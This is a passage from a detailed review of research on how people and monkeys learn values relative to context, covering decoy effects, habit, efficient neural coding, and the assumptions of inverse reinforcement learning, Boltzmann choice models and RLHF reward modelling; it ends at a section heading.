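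Two other experiments, with 30 and 24 participants, tested whether the sudden change of partners had simply confused people. In one comparison, people chose between a symbol that had won 70% of the time and one that had won 50% of the time, after each had won 20 percentage points more often than its original partner. They chose at chance, which both relative learning and confusion predict. In another comparison, the two symbols had won equally often, for instance 80% of the time, but one had been paired with a 20% symbol and the other with a 60% symbol. People preferred the symbol with the poorer partner, a consistent preference that confusion would not produce.

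These results cover only the first choice after the switch, because people then saw the outcomes of their new choices and began to relearn. They took several trials to settle on the better symbol, and some bias towards the symbol with the poor partner remained late in the new phase. So feedback helps people correct the bias, but a person who makes a choice only once won't get that feedback.

Klein and colleagues also scanned the brains of the 24 people in the second experiment. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, followed the difference between the outcomes of the chosen symbol and the other one. The researchers found no region that updated each symbol's value separately. This is weak evidence that the brain has no separate values, because they note that such values might exist too briefly for a scanner to detect.

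In a transfer test, an option's old partner is no longer on the screen, so it can affect the choice only through what people carried over from learning. Bavard and colleagues checked this with a model that stores amounts accurately and rescales them only at the moment of choice. That model described people's choices in the transfer test worse than any of the others.

### Which neighbours count

Researchers disagree about how people rescale what they learn. Two formulas are the main candidates:

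range adaptation: (outcome − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome)

divisive normalisation: outcome / sum of all the outcomes in the context

Suppose a symbol worth 50 points appears beside one worth 14. Range adaptation gives the 50-point symbol a value of 1, since it is the best available, and divisive normalisation gives it 50/64, or 0.78. If a third symbol worth 32 appears with them, range adaptation still gives 1 because the range has not changed, but divisive normalisation gives 50/96, or 0.52.

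Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, used this difference to test the formulas in experiments with 500 people in total. The best symbols from contexts of three did not lose value, and people chose them slightly more often in the transfer phase than the best symbols from contexts of two. This is good evidence against divisive normalisation of learned outcomes, though much of the earlier support for the formula comes from choices between things whose value people can already see, such as snacks and lotteries.

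Range adaptation doesn't fully explain people's choices either. In a context of 14, 50 and 86 points, it predicts that people will value the middle symbol halfway between the other two, but they treated it as hardly better than the worst. To match their choices, Bavard and Palminteri had to raise the range-adapted value to a power of about 3, which turns a half into an eighth. People also chose symbols worth 86 points more often than symbols worth 50, even though both had been the best in their own contexts. Range adaptation gives both the same value, so people must have kept some knowledge of the amounts.

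A further experiment with 200 people showed that the middle symbol's value depends on more than the range. In some contexts the best symbol was visible but unavailable on many trials, so people had to choose between the other two and usually took the middle one. In the transfer phase they valued it about halfway between the best and the worst. The outcomes had not changed, but people had chosen the middle symbol more often, and it had more often been the best one available.

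These effects also appear when people rate options directly. Bavard and Palminteri asked people to rate each symbol's average value from 0 to 100, and the ratings of symbols worth 50 points depended on where those symbols fell in the range. Choices simulated from the ratings almost perfectly reproduced how often people chose each symbol. So, at least in this task, asking people what an option is worth instead of watching them choose does not remove the influence of context.

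Most of this work comes from a few laboratories using similar tasks, but some evidence suggests that the effect is general. *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2024) tested 561 people and found context-dependent learning in every country, whereas aversion to risk in described lotteries differed between countries. *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering* (Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues, 2009) let people bid money for relief from pain. The amount they paid depended strongly on how intense their recent pains had been and how much cash they had just received, but not on their overall wealth. Pain is a useful comparison with the symbols because people feel it directly and don't have to learn by trial and error that it is bad.

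### Decoys

A shopper's choice may also depend on what else is on offer. Suppose he can't decide between a $200 phone with a 20-hour battery and a $300 phone with a 30-hour battery. The shop then adds a third phone, which costs $320 and lasts 26 hours. It is worse than the $300 phone on both price and battery life, but it lasts longer than the $200 phone. Such a decoy tends to draw people to the option that beats it in both respects, which here is the $300 phone. This is called the *attraction effect*, and it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding a third option does not change the relative odds of choosing the first two.

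Range adaptation can produce the effect. A buyer might score each phone from 0 to 1 on price and on battery, according to where it falls between the worst and the best on display, and add the two scores. With two phones, each is best in one respect and worst in the other, so they tie at 1. The decoy widens the gap between the lowest and highest prices from $100 to $120. The $300 phone is no longer the most expensive, so it now scores 20/120, or 0.17, for price and wins by 1.17 to 1. But a decoy that cost $300 and lasted 26 hours would not change either range, and the original two would still tie. If people are drawn to the $300 phone even then, they must be responding to something else, such as how easy it is to justify choosing a phone that clearly beats another.

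He may also be learning from the decoy. If he doesn't know what a good battery costs, a shop that asks $320 for 26 hours gives him some reason to think $300 for 30 hours is a fair price. Changing his mind would then be reasonable, as in the banana groves.

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) showed the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, using hypothetical choices among products such as cars and beers. Later attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it when people compared numbers, as in the phone example, but mostly not when they saw pictures or tried the products. In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) found a reliable effect in 11 of 91 attempts.

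Huber, Payne and Puto replied, in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014), that the effect occurs only when people notice that one option beats the decoy and don't already have a strong preference. These conditions are sensible but exclude many real purchases. The effect can also reverse. In *When the Good Looks Bad* (2018), Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling asked people to pick the largest of several rectangles, and found that a decoy could make them less likely to choose the similar but better option.

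The evidence for decoy effects is weaker than the evidence from transfer tests. Adding an option sometimes changes how people choose between two others, but knowing that the added option is bad isn't enough to predict which way their choices will shift.

### Rescaling, winning or habit

Psychologists largely agree that people in transfer tests favour symbols that did well in their old contexts, but they disagree about why. The reason affects what we can say about a person's values. If she stores rescaled amounts, as Bavard and colleagues propose, she has partly lost track of what the symbols pay. She may instead enjoy getting the best result on offer, like a shopper who loves a bargain, in which case she is pursuing something she wants. Or she may know what the symbols pay and choose from habit.

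Molinaro and Collins defend the idea that people enjoy getting the best result. In their model, a person gets an internal reward of 1 for the best outcome available and 0 otherwise, and learns from a weighted sum of this reward and the actual payment. For the 2018 experiment, this is mathematically the same as the mixture of relative and absolute value, so every number in the table above follows from either account, and no analysis of those choices could tell the two apart.

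One experiment tested whether people rescale the value of an option by the range of its whole set, or reward themselves for getting the best outcome available. Fifty people learned about two sets of three symbols, worth about 14, 50 and 86 points in each set. All three symbols of a set often appeared together, which gave both sets the same range. On other trials only two appeared, and then the first set's middle symbol always appeared with the 14-point symbol, while the second set's always appeared with the 86-point one. If people rescale by range, they should value the two middle symbols equally. If they reward themselves for getting the best outcome, they should prefer the first set's middle symbol, because it was more often the best one available.

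When people chose between the two middle symbols, they picked the first 76% of the time. They also rated it 56 out of 100 on average, against 39 for the other. Molinaro and Collins replicated the result with 55 new people. Range adaptation would also favour the first symbol if people treated each pair as a separate context. To address this possibility, Molinaro and Collins ran a control experiment that kept the unavailable third symbol and its outcome on the screen, and they report that the result held.

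The result does not rule out habit. A person who chooses sensibly will pick the first middle symbol nearly every time it is paired with the 14-point symbol, and will hardly ever pick the second when it is paired with the 86-point one. By the time of the test, she will have chosen the first far more often than the second.

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025) argue in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* that habit explains most of these findings. In their model, people learn the actual amounts without distortion, but each choice also strengthens a tendency to choose the same symbol in that context again and weakens the tendency to choose the other symbol in the pair. The strength of this habit ranges from 0 to 1 and roughly follows how often the person has recently chosen the symbol. Suppose someone in the 2018 experiment picked the better symbol of each pair 80%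 of the time. Adding habit to average payoff gives the better 10-cent symbol 0.8 + 0.075, or about 0.88, and the worse €1 symbol 0.2 + 0.25, or 0.45. She would choose the 10-cent symbol even though she had learned exactly what both symbols pay.

Wagner and colleagues ran nine new tasks with 351 people. In some of these, two symbols each won about 70% of the time, but one had been paired with a much worse alternative during learning. The first time people could choose between the two, most (73% of 94) preferred the one with the worse alternative, as in Klein and colleagues' work. But people had also chosen that symbol more often during learning, because they soon settle on one option when the comparison is easy.

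Another task tested whether habit or relative value better explained people's choices. Again, two symbols each won 70% of the time. One was paired with a symbol that won 50% of the time, and people saw this pair 50 times. The other was paired with a symbol that won 40% of the time, and people saw that pair only 30 times. People choosing by relative value should prefer the symbol with the 40% partner, while people choosing by habit should prefer the one they had more chances to choose. Only 29% of the 49 participants chose the symbol with the 40% partner.

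This is the most direct evidence for habit, but it has two weaknesses. The partners differed by only 10 percentage points, so the symbols differed little in relative value, and even a modest habit could have outweighed that difference. People had also seen more outcomes from the symbol in the frequent pair, so someone who dislikes uncertainty might prefer it even without a habit of choosing it. Wagner and colleagues found that people tended to be surer of the value of symbols they had chosen more often.

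They also fitted their model to these tasks and to six earlier datasets, including those of Bavard and colleagues, Klein and colleagues, and Bavard and Palminteri. It fitted best in 12 of 15 datasets and second best in the rest. In both of the 2018 experiments, it was the best model for 90% of the participants. But the rival models had no term for repetition, and people tend to repeat their choices. The comparison therefore shows that a model of these choices must include habit, but leaves open whether it must also include relative value or an internal reward. Wagner and colleagues accept that several mechanisms may operate together.

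Earlier tests gave less support to the habit explanation. Klein and colleagues asked whether people preferred the symbols they had chosen more often, and found no significant effect in the comparisons that showed the bias. But their samples were small, and Wagner and colleagues say the effect became reliable mainly when they pooled several datasets. Bavard and colleagues later tested a habit model and judged it inadequate. In that model, habit could add at most 1 to a symbol's value, while payments could add about 7.5, so habit may have had too little weight for a fair test.

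Habit alone also does not explain the ratings well. Someone who has learned the right amounts, and merely tends to repeat her choices, should still be able to say what each symbol pays. Yet Wagner and colleagues found that people rated symbols higher if they had chosen them more often, even among symbols that paid the same. Perhaps choosing a symbol makes people value it more, or perhaps they are unsure of its value and infer it from their past choices, but either way their beliefs about the symbols are distorted.

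The experiments with unavailable symbols don't settle the matter either. When people chose the middle symbol more often, it could have gained value through habit, or because choosing the best available option was internally rewarding. When Wagner and colleagues reanalysed these data, their model fitted considerably better if it assumed that choices made while the best symbol was unavailable built no habit. This counts against the simplest version of their theory, in which those choices should have made the middle symbol habitual.

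Comparisons between symbols that pay the same and differ in only one other respect would separate the accounts. To test for habit, the experimenter would show people two symbols equally often, alongside equally good alternatives, but sometimes make the choice for them, so that they chose one symbol themselves more often than the other. A preference for that symbol could not come from its range, its rank or how well they knew it. To test for an internal reward, people would choose two symbols equally often from sets with the same range, but one would more often be the best available.

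Testing for relative value would require symbols that are never the best option. One 50-point symbol could appear with symbols worth 14 and 86, and another 50-point symbol with symbols worth 40 and 86. Under range adaptation, which scales each value between the lowest and highest on offer, the first is worth 0.5 and the second about 0.22. If people had chosen both equally often, neither habit nor an internal reward for getting the best outcome would favour either one. A consistent preference for the first would then be strong evidence that people rescale what they learn.

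## Why might a well-adapted mind value things relative to context?

Someone who prefers a symbol paying 7.5 cents to one paying 25 is making a mistake, whether it comes from rescaling or from habit. But people seldom face comparisons like those in a transfer test. They usually choose between things that appear together, and a brain with limited capacity may choose better if it measures value on a scale that fits the context. This applies to value the idea of efficient coding, which Summerfield and Tsetsos use to explain distortions in perception.

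### Ten levels and two contexts

Suppose a person can register only ten levels of value, and she chooses between options in two contexts. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the large context and from 0 to 1 in the small one. On a fixed scale, level one covers values from 0 to 1, level two covers 1 to 2, and so on. She can usually tell options apart in the large context, but every option in the small context falls into level one, so there she can only guess which is better.

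An adapted scale uses all ten levels in whichever context she is in. Each level then covers 0.1 in the small context, so she can easily tell 0.35 from 0.75. However, a level no longer stands for a fixed amount. Level eight means 7 to 8 in the large context and 0.7 to 0.8 in the small one. If she remembers only the levels, she will prefer an option worth 0.75 (level eight in the small context) to one worth 2.5 (level three in the large context). People make the same kind of error in transfer tests.

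The table shows how often she would pick the worse of two random options, if she guesses whenever both are at the same level.

| Where the two options come from | Errors on a fixed scale | Errors on an adapted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the large context | 5% | 5% |
| Both from the small context | 50% | 5% |
| One from each | 5% | 45% |

Whether adaptation is worthwhile depends on how often she has to choose across contexts. It reduces her total number of errors as long as cross-context choices are no more than about 1.1 times as common as choices within the small context. But she usually loses more value from a cross-context error, because the options differ by more. On average, adaptation gains her about 0.165 units of value per choice in the small context and loses her about 1.34 per choice across contexts. If she cares about value rather than the number of errors, adaptation is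 worthwhile only when small-context choices outnumber cross-context ones by more than about eight to one.

She could avoid the trade-off by remembering the scale as well as the level. "Level eight, small context" converts back to about 0.75, and "level three, large context" to about 2.5, so she would choose correctly. This takes more memory and another calculation, though she needs only one record of the range for each context. Cross-context errors therefore come from adapting the scale and then forgetting it or failing to use it.

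### How neurons might fit values into a limited range

Real neurons have a limit of this kind. They cannot fire at less than zero spikes per second or at more than a few hundred, as Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012), in *A Range-Normalization Model of Context-Dependent Choice*, point out. Range adaptation and divisive normalisation can both describe how neurons fit values into that range. Under range adaptation, the firing rate is the range-adapted value multiplied by the neuron's maximum rate. The version of divisive normalisation used for neurons adds two numbers, β and σ:

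divisive normalisation: firing rate = maximum rate × (β + value) / (σ + value + sum of the other options' values)

In this formula, β helps to set how much the neuron fires when nothing is on offer, and a larger σ makes it less sensitive to value. In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) estimated these numbers from single neurons in two monkeys choosing between a guaranteed amount of water and a gamble. Typical estimates were a maximum of 20 spikes per second, a β of 80 microlitres and a σ of 90. With these numbers, a neuron that responds to a 120-microlitre option fires about 15 times a second when the alternative is 60 microlitres, but only about 9 times when it is 240. Under range adaptation, the alternative would make no difference unless it changed the range.

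Divisive normalisation fitted these neurons better than range adaptation did, but it fitted poorly when only one of the two options could bring a reward, which left the monkeys no real choice. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes neurons in a nearby region that behave differently. Each responds to the amount of one juice, adapts to the range of that juice, and ignores whatever other juice is on offer. The brain may therefore use both kinds of rescaling. The behavioural experiments also showed that neither formula alone accounts for the values people learn.

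### The best code depends on what it is for

In the example, equal steps work well because all the values within a context are equally likely. When some values are more common than others, the best spacing depends on the purpose.

A neuron carries the most information when it uses each of its response levels equally often, because a level that rarely occurs is wasted and one that almost always occurs reveals little. In *A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity*, Laughlin (1981) found that certain neurons in the fly's eye closely match this rule. Their response to a given contrast roughly followed the proportion of contrasts in natural scenes that are lower than that one, so it changed most steeply across the most common contrasts.

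Making as few errors as possible leads to the same spacing, at least in a simple model that Robson proposed in 2001. Robson and Robalino (2025) explain the derivation in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. A creature takes whichever of two options is at the higher level, and guesses if both are at the same level. If a proportion *p* of all options falls into a level, then both options fall into it with probability *p*², and half of those guesses are wrong. The overall error rate is therefore half the sum of *p*² across the levels, which is smallest when every *p* is the same. With ten levels, each should hold a tenth of the options, and the error rate is 5%.

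A creature could find this spacing without knowing in advance which values are common. Robson and Robalino describe a rule that moves the boundaries of a level slightly closer together each time an option falls into it. Frequently used levels shrink and the others expand, until all are used about equally often. If options keep improving, the boundaries lag behind and new options look better than they otherwise would, which might help explain why people like their income to rise.

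The best spacing of value levels changes if the aim is to minimise the average loss of fitness rather than the number of errors. Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, shows that the value scale should then be steep where choices are frequent and mistakes greatly reduce fitness. Suppose a creature can distinguish only ten levels of value, and half of its options are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half evenly between 1 and 10. It makes the fewest errors by using five levels for each half, but confusing two options in the upper half usually loses more fitness. Using three levels for the lower half and seven for the upper raises the error rate from 5% to about 6% but reduces the average loss by about 26%.

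The best code for one task may discard most of the information. Rustichini and colleagues give the example of a monkey that values one drop of juice A as much as two drops of juice B. If it always chooses between one drop of A and zero to five drops of B, it needs to know only whether there are more than two drops of B. The ideal neuron for this task would jump from low to high activity at two drops and respond the same way to three drops as to five.

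Their recordings from monkeys in similar tasks showed nothing like this jump. Across 447 neural responses, activity rose or fell with the amount of juice in a nearly straight line, though other patterns would have conveyed more information or earned more reward. The neurons adjusted the steepness of the line to the range of amounts, but not its shape to the task. So "efficient" here means only that a fairly rigid code makes one useful adjustment.

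### Other options as evidence

Under efficient coding, the effect of context on value is a drawback that comes with greater precision. But a sensible person might take notice of the other options for a different reason, because they may help her work out what an option is worth, much as the grove helped the forager judge a banana. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) uses this idea to explain decoy effects.

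In their model, people are unreliable at calculating an option's overall value but fairly good at seeing which of two options is better in a single respect. For example, someone might have to choose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15. The expected values are $9.96 and $10.05, which are too close to tell apart by rough mental arithmetic. If a 62% chance of $13 is added as a third option, the $15 gamble beats it in both probability and prize, while the $12 gamble beats it only in probability. If the third gamble is typical, beating it in both respects is some evidence that the $15 gamble is good, so it makes sense to choose it. If the third gamble had instead been a 78% chance of $10, the same reasoning would have favoured the $12 gamble.

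A person who reasons like this would switch between the first two gambles depending on the third, even though she always wants the most money. In an earlier experiment by Wedell that used these gambles, people switched this way in about 20% of pairs of choices.

In Howes and colleagues' simulations, a chooser who combined rough calculation with simple comparisons earned more than one who used calculation alone. The switching disappeared when the calculation was perfect and generally became more common as the calculation got noisier. The model also predicted no switching when a control decoy favoured neither gamble, as Wedell found.

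All this depends on the third option being a fair sample of what is available. A shop breaks that condition if it stocks a $320 phone just to make the $300 one look good. The buyer's inference, which would serve him well elsewhere, then leads him to the phone the shop wants to sell.

If a decoy provides only weak evidence, it should matter less when one option is obviously better. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) found that decoys still influenced people when the two main options differed in expected value, unless the difference was large. This fits the theory, but it also fits any account in which decoys have a small effect on choice.

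*Learning What to Want* objects to the idea that extra options gradually reveal a fixed underlying value. If they did, someone who had learned from a decoy should keep her new preference after the decoy was removed, and experimenters should not be able to produce the same reversal repeatedly, though they can. This is a good argument against the idea that decoys lead to lasting discoveries about value, but it is weaker against Howes and colleagues' model. In that model, the chooser makes a new, error-prone calculation each time and remembers nothing from the last one, so the decoy can help her each time.

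Rescaling is still a serious rival explanation for decoy effects. Soltani and colleagues showed people three gambles for eight seconds, removed one, and gave them two seconds to choose between the other two. Decoys that differed greatly from the other gambles strongly affected people's choices, while similar ones had no significant effect. Range adaptation predicts this, because a more extreme decoy stretches the range further.

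An experimenter could help separate the explanations by telling people how the decoy was chosen. If they know that someone deliberately picked a bad gamble, it tells them nothing about the others, so they should ignore it if decoys work by providing information. It should still affect them if decoys work by stretching the range.

### When exact values aren't worth the effort

A person who could learn absolute values may still have good reason not to. If she will only ever choose within fixed pairs, she just needs to remember which option in each pair is better. Learning the exact value of every option would take more time and attention without improving her choices.

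Greater precision also brings diminishing returns. In Robson's model, going from ten levels to twenty cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, but going from twenty to forty cuts it by only another 1.25 percentage points. Robson and Robalino conclude that the best number of levels balances better decisions against the resources that sharper perception requires. Judging options relative to their range also saves effort. As Soltani and colleagues point out, comparing ten phones pair by pair on price and battery life takes 90 comparisons, whereas range adaptation requires only the highest and lowest value of each feature.

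By the resource-rational standard, relative values are best when the effort they save is worth more than the money lost on occasional bad choices across contexts. The theory also implies that people should make the effort to learn absolute values when they expect to need them, a prediction that experimenters can test.

### Adapted neurons and unbiased choices

Efficient coding does not by itself imply that preferences change with context. Rustichini and colleagues consider neurons that respond to amounts of two juices. Suppose juice A ranges from zero to two drops and juice B from zero to five. One drop of A is half its maximum, so it produces the same activity as 2.5 drops of B. If the experimenter raises B's maximum to ten drops, the neurons adapt, and one drop of A now produces the same activity as five drops of B. A monkey that simply compared the firing rates would then value A twice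 as highly, relative to B, as before.

They tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If monkeys compared raw firing rates, the relative value of the juices should have changed by a factor of two between the halves of a session. The average ratio between the halves was 1.006, so it barely changed. A later stage in the brain therefore presumably corrects for the adaptation, perhaps by giving more weight to signals from neurons that cover a wider range. For example, five drops out of a possible five produce full activity and five out of ten produce half, but multiplying each activity level by its range gives five in both cases. This is equivalent to remembering the scale in the ten-level example.

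Adaptation in neurons is useful even if the brain later undoes its effect. Neural activity is noisy, and adaptation makes the signal larger before the noise gets in. Rescaling the signal afterwards restores its meaning without losing that advantage. Similarly, it helps to record a quiet speaker with the microphone turned up, even if one later lowers the volume.

If this is right, a narrower range should make choices more reliable without changing what the animal prefers. Across 164 sessions, Rustichini and colleagues found that monkeys' choices became less consistent as the range of values grew, although the correlations were moderate (−0.41 in one monkey and −0.26 in the other).

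Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, ran a more controlled test. Two monkeys faced identical choices between juices, mixed in with other trials in which the amounts of juice varied either a little or a lot. Their choices were more sensitive to the amount of juice when the amounts in the other trials varied less. The exchange rate at which they were indifferent between the juices did not measurably change.

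The gain from adaptation could be large, but researchers cannot switch adaptation off to measure it, so Rustichini and colleagues estimated it by simulation. On a scale where always taking the better option loses 0% and choosing at random loses 100%, their monkeys lost about 5%. Making the monkeys' simulated choices half as sensitive to value raised the loss to 15%, and making them a tenth as sensitive raised it to 55%. It is unclear which of these figures is closest to what monkeys without adaptation would lose.

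The correction sometimes seems incomplete. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys partly rescaled the value of juice to fit the current block of choices.

*Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* (Brochard, Daunizeau and Kahnt, 2024) reanalysed two studies in which people accepted or rejected gambles. The possible gains covered a wider range in one study than in the other. In the paper's model, a wider range makes each extra dollar of gain count for less, so losses weigh more heavily. Participants' loss aversion gradually adapted to the range of gains, as the model predicted. But the two groups came from separate studies and may have differed in other ways.

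Given these results, efficient coding explains noisy choices better than it explains preference reversals. It can explain reversals only if the correction failed. That is plausible for transfer tests, where people have to recall options from two contexts and the scale that went with each. The monkeys had an easier task, because they could keep seeing the full range of both juices in every block. Rustichini and colleagues suggest that some framing effects might also arise if the correction takes longer than the adaptation.

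### Can a constraint excuse anything?

These theories can make almost any behaviour look optimal, so a sceptic may raise the same objection to them that Rahnev and Denison raised about perception. A theorist can choose the number of levels, the aim of the code, the penalty for effort and what counts as the context, and can adjust all four after seeing the data.

Some of the work described above is open to this complaint. The neurons that Rustichini and colleagues recorded had slightly curved responses, close to what would be best if every combination of amounts were equally likely. In the monkeys' actual task, the combinations were far from equally likely. An equal spread may resemble the choices that monkeys' ancestors faced, but nobody has measured those. Howes and colleagues adjusted three numbers, including one for how much people distort probabilities, to match the size of Wedell's effects.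 Their claim that noisy calculation produces reversals doesn't depend on those adjustments, but the close numerical fit does.

One reply is to measure the constraint separately. Howes and colleagues cite experiments in which people win points for touching a target and lose them for touching a penalty area. Researchers can measure how widely a person's touches scatter, calculate where someone with that scatter should aim, and compare this with where she actually aims, without adjusting the theory to fit her choices. Work on value has rarely met this standard, because how precisely someone registers value and how much effort a comparison takes are much harder to measure than how accurately she points.

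Another reply is to predict how behaviour will change with the task. Juechems, Altun and colleagues did this in *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (2022), with 46 people who played consultants to makers of replica cars and antiques. In each of two rounds, participants learned the market prices of six items, arranged in three pairs, and then advised on which to produce. The Uncrossed group gave advice only about the original pairs, while the Crossed group also compared items from different pairs. After the first round, the Crossed group had reason to expect such comparisons again. If people learn values in one fixed way, both groups should have learned the second set of prices in the same way.

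In a surprise test on all possible pairs, the Crossed group was more accurate, by somewhere between 3 and 20 percentage points. The most revealing comparisons involved an item with an average price of 280, which people had learned about alongside a 250 item. They had learned about a 300 item alongside a 330 item, and a 320 item alongside a 390 item. If people value each item as a fraction of the better one in its pair, the 280 item scores 1, the 300 item 0.91 and the 320 item 0.82. As this predicts, the Uncrossed group tended to prefer the 280 item to both of the others, while the Crossed group slightly favoured the more valuable items. The difference between the groups was clear for the 320 item and borderline for the 300 item.

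*Training diversity promotes absolute-value-guided choice* likewise reports that more varied training leads people to choose more by absolute value.

Habit may have contributed to the result, since people who advise only on the original pairs get more practice at picking the local winner. The Crossed group may also have become more careful in general after a harder first round. But the cost-of-thinking theory predicts that people will take more care over prices when they expect to need them.

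The experiment is also evidence against explaining relative valuation by limited neural capacity alone. Because group assignment was random, the Crossed group had no more capacity than the Uncrossed group, yet its members learned values closer to absolute. The Uncrossed group could probably have done the same, but their first round gave them no reason to.

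## What do reward-inference methods assume, and what do they get wrong when value is relative?

Juechems and colleagues had set the prices themselves, so they could tell that people had learned distorted ones. A program that infers values has only people's choices as evidence, so it needs a formula for how likely each choice is, given what the person values. The usual formulas give each option a single score that doesn't depend on the other options available. If people value things relatively, these scores can predict their choices well and still misstate what the options are worth to them.

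### If people always choose the best option

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to extract a reward function from behaviour that they assumed to be optimal. For a single choice, the assumption is simple. If a person chooses option *a*, then

value(*a*) ≥ value(*b*), for every other available option *b*.

When one action affects what the person can do later, the comparison has to include future rewards. Suppose that *R* lists the reward in each situation, *P*₁ gives the chances of moving from each situation to each other one under the observed actions, and *P*ₐ gives the same chances under some alternative action. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. The observed behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative,

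(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ)(*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 in every situation,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The part (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹*R* is the total future reward from each situation if the person carries on as observed. The condition therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to situations at least as good as those the alternative leads to.

Many reward functions meet this condition, including any that gives every situation the same reward, because then nothing the person does makes a difference. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. They suggest choosing, from the functions that fit, one that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the most. This sensibly avoids trivial answers, but it isn't based on evidence about people.

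The assumption of optimality works badly for the shopper who drove half an hour further to save $8 on a phone but not to save $20 on a camera. Suppose his reward is *m* for each dollar he saves, minus *t* for each extra hour he spends. If he chose optimally, then 8*m* ≥ *t*/2 for the phone and 20*m* ≤ *t*/2 for the camera. Both cannot be true if he likes saving money. Either *m* and *t* are both zero, so he cares about neither money nor time, or both are negative, so he dislikes saving money and enjoys driving. In the second case, the pleasure of the drive outweighs the pain of saving $8 but not the pain of saving $20.

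If we assume that every choice is optimal, even one random slip can ruin the inference. Someone who picks the better of two symbols 80% of the time picks the worse one the other 20%, and both choices can be optimal only if the symbols are equally good.

### If people make random mistakes

Most later methods let people make mistakes, but assume that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The *Boltzmann model* expresses this as

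probability of choosing *a* = exp(β × value(*a*)) / sum of exp(β × value(*b*)) over all available options *b*, including *a*.

The parameter β measures how reliably the person chooses the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always taking the best one. If β is 2.77 per euro and one option is worth 50 cents more to her than another, she is four times as likely to choose it as the other. If it is worth €1 more, she is sixteen times as likely.

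*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the formula to the psychologist Duncan Luce. In Luce's theory, the chance of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the available options. The Boltzmann model adds the assumption that desirability grows exponentially with value.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, describes Boltzmann rationality as the default model of imperfectly reliable choice in reinforcement learning. The model can cover many kinds of behaviour. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats various forms of human feedback as choices from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options, and warns that inference may suffer if the program assumes the wrong set. For example, a shopper's choice of a $300 phone is different evidence about his preferences if he compared it with one other phone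 than if he compared it with twenty.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the model to someone who is still learning what the options are worth. It assumes that the errors in her estimates shrink towards zero on average as she gains experience. That is reasonable for many kinds of learning, but the participants in Bavard and colleagues' experiment seem to have shifted towards relative values as they practised. Waiting until such a person has practised a lot could therefore make the inference worse.

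### Choosing between two answers

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann formula simplifies to the *Bradley–Terry model*:

probability of preferring *A* to *B* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of *A* − score of *B*))).

There is no separate β because the scores absorb it. A difference of 1.39 means people prefer *A* four times out of five, and a difference of zero means they are equally likely to prefer either option.

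*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains how developers use the formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. People mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

The formula assumes that a preference between two answers reflects the difference between their fixed scores, plus random error. If context systematically changes how people see the answers, the training cannot represent this effect, and it ends up in the scores.

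### The same odds in every context

The Boltzmann model implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. To see why, divide the probability of choosing *a* by the probability of choosing *b*. Both have the same sum underneath, so it cancels:

probability of *a* / probability of *b* = exp(β × (value(*a*) − value(*b*))).

In this model, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on those two options, so adding a third cannot change them. If a shopper is equally likely to choose either of two phones, and a third then attracts 4% of his choices, the model requires the original two to get 48% each. The attraction effect violates this, because adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not the other, shifts choices toward the one it is worse than.

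Conversely, Pitis derives the Boltzmann model from the assumption that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values. Suppose *A* is better than *B* by *x*, and *B* is better than *C* by *y*. The odds of *A* over *C* must equal the odds of *A* over *B* multiplied by the odds of *B* over *C*. Since *A* is better than *C* by *x* + *y*, adding value differences must multiply the odds. If better options are always more likely to be chosen, the odds must therefore be an exponential function of the value difference, as in the Boltzmann model.

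The argument needs at least three options, because with two, any formula that makes the better option more likely as the difference between them grows satisfies the assumption. Pitis also offers the result as guidance for designing artificial agents, so it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

People can violate the assumption for good reasons. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If people are equally likely to choose "dog" or "cat", then adding "feline" should split the cat lovers between two words without changing how many people choose "dog". The Boltzmann model instead gives each word a third of the choices.

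Bobu and colleagues tested a similar case with people recruited online. One group chose between two equally short routes round an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same routes plus two more that resembled the one on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% would now go left, but 41% of the 37 people did. Bobu and colleagues' proposed model, which gives less weight to options that resemble others, predicts 47.5%. That is closer to the observed 41%, though with so few people the test could easily have missed a real difference between the two.

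### A worked example with 10 cents and a euro

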